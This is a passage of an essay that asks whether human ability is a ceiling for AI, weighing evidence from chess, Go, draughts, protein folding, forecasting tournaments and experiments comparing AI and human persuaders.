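ines' ratings come from games against other engines and the human ratings come from games against people.

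Chess engines improved at least as fast after passing humans as before, whereas the ceiling argument would lead us to expect them to slow down. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that engines played at an Elo rating of about 800 in 1957. In 2006 Rybka reached 2902, above any human rating before or since, and by July 2020 the best engine on the same list had 3558. Engines therefore gained about 43 points a year up to 2006 and about 47 a year afterwards. The 2020 engine would be expected to score about 98% against the 2006 one.

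The rating for 1957 is unreliable, since AI Impacts could not find its original source. But even if it is off by 300 points in either direction, the earlier rate would be between 37 and 49 points a year, so there is no sign of a slowdown at human level.

AI Impacts thinks the best human players' ratings are probably higher than they would have been without engines to learn from.

### Go, draughts and proteins

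Go followed a similar course, though the record above human level is shorter. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), Katja Grace dates the first Go program to 1968 and programs better than human beginners to 1987 at the latest. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without human games. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke, a gain of about 360 points by the Elo formula.

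But progress in draughts did end. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) describes how the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, in 1994, before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 researchers worked out how either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position. No player, however intelligent, can beat an opponent who follows that strategy. The only improvement left is to win more often against people who make mistakes.

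Outside games, DeepMind's AlphaFold uses a protein's sequence of amino acids to predict the shape the protein folds into. Shah and colleagues count it as superhuman because it does this more accurately than the most capable scientists. This is weaker evidence about a ceiling on human minds than the chess record is, because people have never specialised in predicting these shapes unaided, and scientists normally find them by experiment. Testers score AlphaFold against experimental results, so they can't detect an improvement smaller than the errors in those experiments.

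### How wide the human range is

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, has argued that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the distance between species. He places a mouse far below a chimpanzee, a chimpanzee well below an ordinary person, and an ordinary person almost level with Einstein. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander explains that on this view, if AI took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee and ten more to reach an ordinary person, it might match Einstein the next day.

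One reason to expect AI to pass quickly through the range of human ability is that all human brains are so alike. If a tiny difference in the brain separates a slow thinker from a genius, engineers should be able to cross the gap quickly. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, objects that similar brains need not be equally easy to build. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars, some of which barely move because a part is broken. Repairing one might take only an afternoon, because it already contains nearly all the design work for a fast car. Someone whose home-made car has just reached two miles an hour still has most of that work to do.

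If harmful mutations impair brains the way broken parts impair cars, people will differ in intelligence no matter how hard it is to design a better brain. Grace concludes that we can infer little from these differences about how fast AI will cross the human range.

She then turned to the record of how long machines had taken to cross the human performance range. AI Impacts (2020) adds the computer game StarCraft, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers a photo-labelling test.

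| Task | Range crossed | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to best player | 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to best player | 33 to 38 |
| Go | Beginner to best player | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Labelling photographs | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* adds that experts in the same field can differ enormously. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

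Grace admits that the table is not a fair sample of mental work, because it consists mostly of games. It also starts from beginners, who differ from champions mainly in lacking years of practice. A reader pointed out to Grace that machines might take decades to cross a gap created by training, even if people's general intelligence hardly varied. Dates for other tasks are missing because some programs have faced only expert opponents, as *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes.

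Grace also gives a reason why general AI might cross the human range faster than chess engines did. In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015), she estimates that doubling an engine's computing power adds only 30 to 60 Elo points, while doubling the size of a human brain might add about 300. Brain size typically varies by about 10%, so a brain twice the average size would be about seven standard deviations above average. If the correlation between brain size and intelligence is about a third, such a brain would be roughly two standard deviations above average in intelligence, which she converts to 300 points. She calls the calculation very rough. Its main fault is that it applies a correlation found among ordinary people to a difference in brain size far larger than any among them.

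Her figures for engines suggest another reason for caution about the table. If computers doubled in power every 18 months, they did so about 33 times between 1957 and 2006. At 30 to 60 points each, those doublings account for between 1,000 and 2,000 of the 2,100 points that engines gained. The training compute of leading AI models now quadruples every year, and at that rate 33 doublings would take 16 years. The time a machine needs to cross the human range therefore depends on how fast developers increase its resources as well as how wide the range is.

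Alexander found both Yudkowsky's argument and Grace's data convincing, and tried to reconcile them. He suggested that most people may play chess very inefficiently, like someone who owns a powerful computer but must build a calculator out of blocks inside a video game. In that case, we could infer little about the rest of intelligence from progress between bad and good play. But driving uses abilities that evolution gave us, such as recognising and avoiding objects, and self-driving cars also seemed stuck for years between the worst and best human drivers. He also suggested that machines may be far better than us at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average stays within the human range for a long time, though he found it surprising that the average would land there so often.

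The remaining possibility is that the human range really is immense. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, an ordinary person 100 and Einstein 200. Steady progress would then take far longer from an ordinary person to Einstein than from a mouse to a chimpanzee. Alexander noticed the unsettling implication that if evolution could go so far beyond chimpanzees in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the right design exists.

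Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated the distance. This matters for the ceiling argument because a wide range of human ability looks much like a ceiling at first. A system that takes ten years to improve from the level of a mediocre professional to that of the best one will seem to have stalled near human level, even if nothing prevents it from going further.

### Forecasting elections and wars

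Games might be unusual in leaving so much room to improve on human performance. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), argues that in many real tasks people are already close to the best possible performance, because chance decides so much of the outcome. It therefore predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams with simple software. It makes the same prediction about persuading others to act against their own interest.

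A common way to score forecasts shows what it would mean for chance to leave little room. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability that someone gave and what happened, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster says *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>.

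Nobody can reduce the first term, which comes from chance. If an event has a true chance of 70%, a perfect forecaster expects a score of 0.21 and one who says 60% expects 0.22. That gap is so small compared with the effect of luck that it would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 separate questions like this one.

In February 2026 professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. Evidence of parity came sooner, in July 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had matched superforecasters on the institute's own questions. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs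 came second and fifth.

These results don't yet refute the prediction. The institute's test couldn't distinguish the best AI from the superforecasters, but it didn't show that the AI was better. The Cup covers many subjects besides geopolitics, and its entrants compete individually instead of in trained teams. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares tournament results to exhibition matches. Luck could also have helped the winner, but it is less likely to explain why three AIs finished in the top five, especially since another AI, which missed the top five this time, came third in the spring contest.

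The companies' trading profits are weaker evidence. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, one of the companies, turned $35 into $1.94 million on a prediction market in seven months. Such stories make the news because they are exceptional, and a few traders out of many will do extremely well by luck.

But the results do weaken the reasoning behind the prediction, because a forecaster's uncertainty depends partly on what they have found out. Telling the Future describes an AI that read election results in Amharic from official Ethiopian documents and followed Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Its author says a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. A person without time for that research is more uncertain than they need to be.

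People also differ greatly in how well they can predict events. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Someone who had tested only ordinary forecasters might have mistaken their performance for the limit of what is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor will have good evidence that people were near the limit if AI stays level with superforecasters for several years while the underlying models keep improving, but they will have been wrong if it pulls ahead on geopolitical questions.

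### Persuasion

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then had a text conversation, typically lasting about 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them. Participants then rated the proposal again. To account for changes not caused by persuasion, the researchers compared the ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

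The researchers gave the human persuaders a good chance to do well. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, researched them for about eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. In a second experiment, 43 of them had two more sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The table shows the average change in agreement each group caused, in points, and how much larger the AI's effect was.

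| Human persuaders | Change they caused | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI had a larger estimated effect than any of the 275 people in these experiments. The best of them, a coached debater, was 4 points below AI. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

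AI was more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it wrote more. It sent about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write messages of about the debaters' length at about their speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way). Either the models argue only about as well as a champion debater, or a 50-word message limits how persuasive anyone can be.

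None of this tests the prediction directly, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey. The fourth experiment comes closer, since it asked people for real money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. But donors who care about children may well feel that the gift serves their own values. A fair test would compare how well AI and skilled fraudsters get people to accept a plainly bad deal, but few ethics committees would approve it.

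The experiments are evidence against the broader idea that trained people are close to the limit of persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about self-interest, because people may resist much harder when they stand to lose. The results also apply only to text. A canvasser at the door can use voice, expression and personal presence, and a spoken reply of 294 words takes much longer than a second.

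### Limits of the task, the score and the mind

Performance can level off for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence.

| What sets the limit | Example |
|---|---|
| The task | Nobody can beat perfect play at draughts |
| The score | Someone who already rates a policy at 95 out of 100 can move only five points towards it |
| The mind | A debater can't find and write down facts as fast as AI |

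The ceiling argument is about limits of the mind, but a graph that flattens near human level could reflect any of the three. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over people was 8.7 points among participants initially fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 among those initially fairly favourable. AI may be better at winning over opponents, or, as they point out, favourable participants may have had less room to move on the scale. A researcher who had tested only favourable participants might have concluded that AI was barely better than people.

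People can mistake the limits of a task for the limits of the mind. If the best person and the best machine make equally accurate forecasts, all the remaining error may be due to chance, or both may be missing information that a better forecaster would find. The tie doesn't show which explanation is right, but more accurate forecasts by anyone else would rule out the first.

### From single tasks to general ability

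Chess engines beat the best human players, which is enough to show that human performance is not the limit on every task. This is much weaker evidence against a ceiling on general intelligence, because an engine's strength at chess doesn't carry over to anything else. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, argues that excellent performance at one type of task cannot justify assumptions about a system's wider abilities. By the same reasoning, a strange mistake on an easy question doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

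The list of victories is also a biased sample. A reader of Alexander's essay pointed out that people hold contests between humans and machines only where both have a chance. Nobody holds one in compiling spreadsheets, where machines would win at once, or in charming voters at a party, where they would lose. The contests that make the news also tend to have clear scores, which developers need to train a machine.

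The forecasting and persuasion results are better evidence of generality than chess is. Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which also write code and answer questions. The winning forecasting systems also run on language models, though they add specialised software and data. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan accepts that significant generalisation from games to more open-ended tasks would count against his view that the outside world limits the speed of AI progress.

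How far such skills carry over is still uncertain, even within forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes ordinary questions, such as whether a party will win an election, from conditional ones, such as how its victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year before the essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions. Specialists consulted for the essay expected gradual improvement but thought that AI still trailed the best superforecasters on conditional questions.
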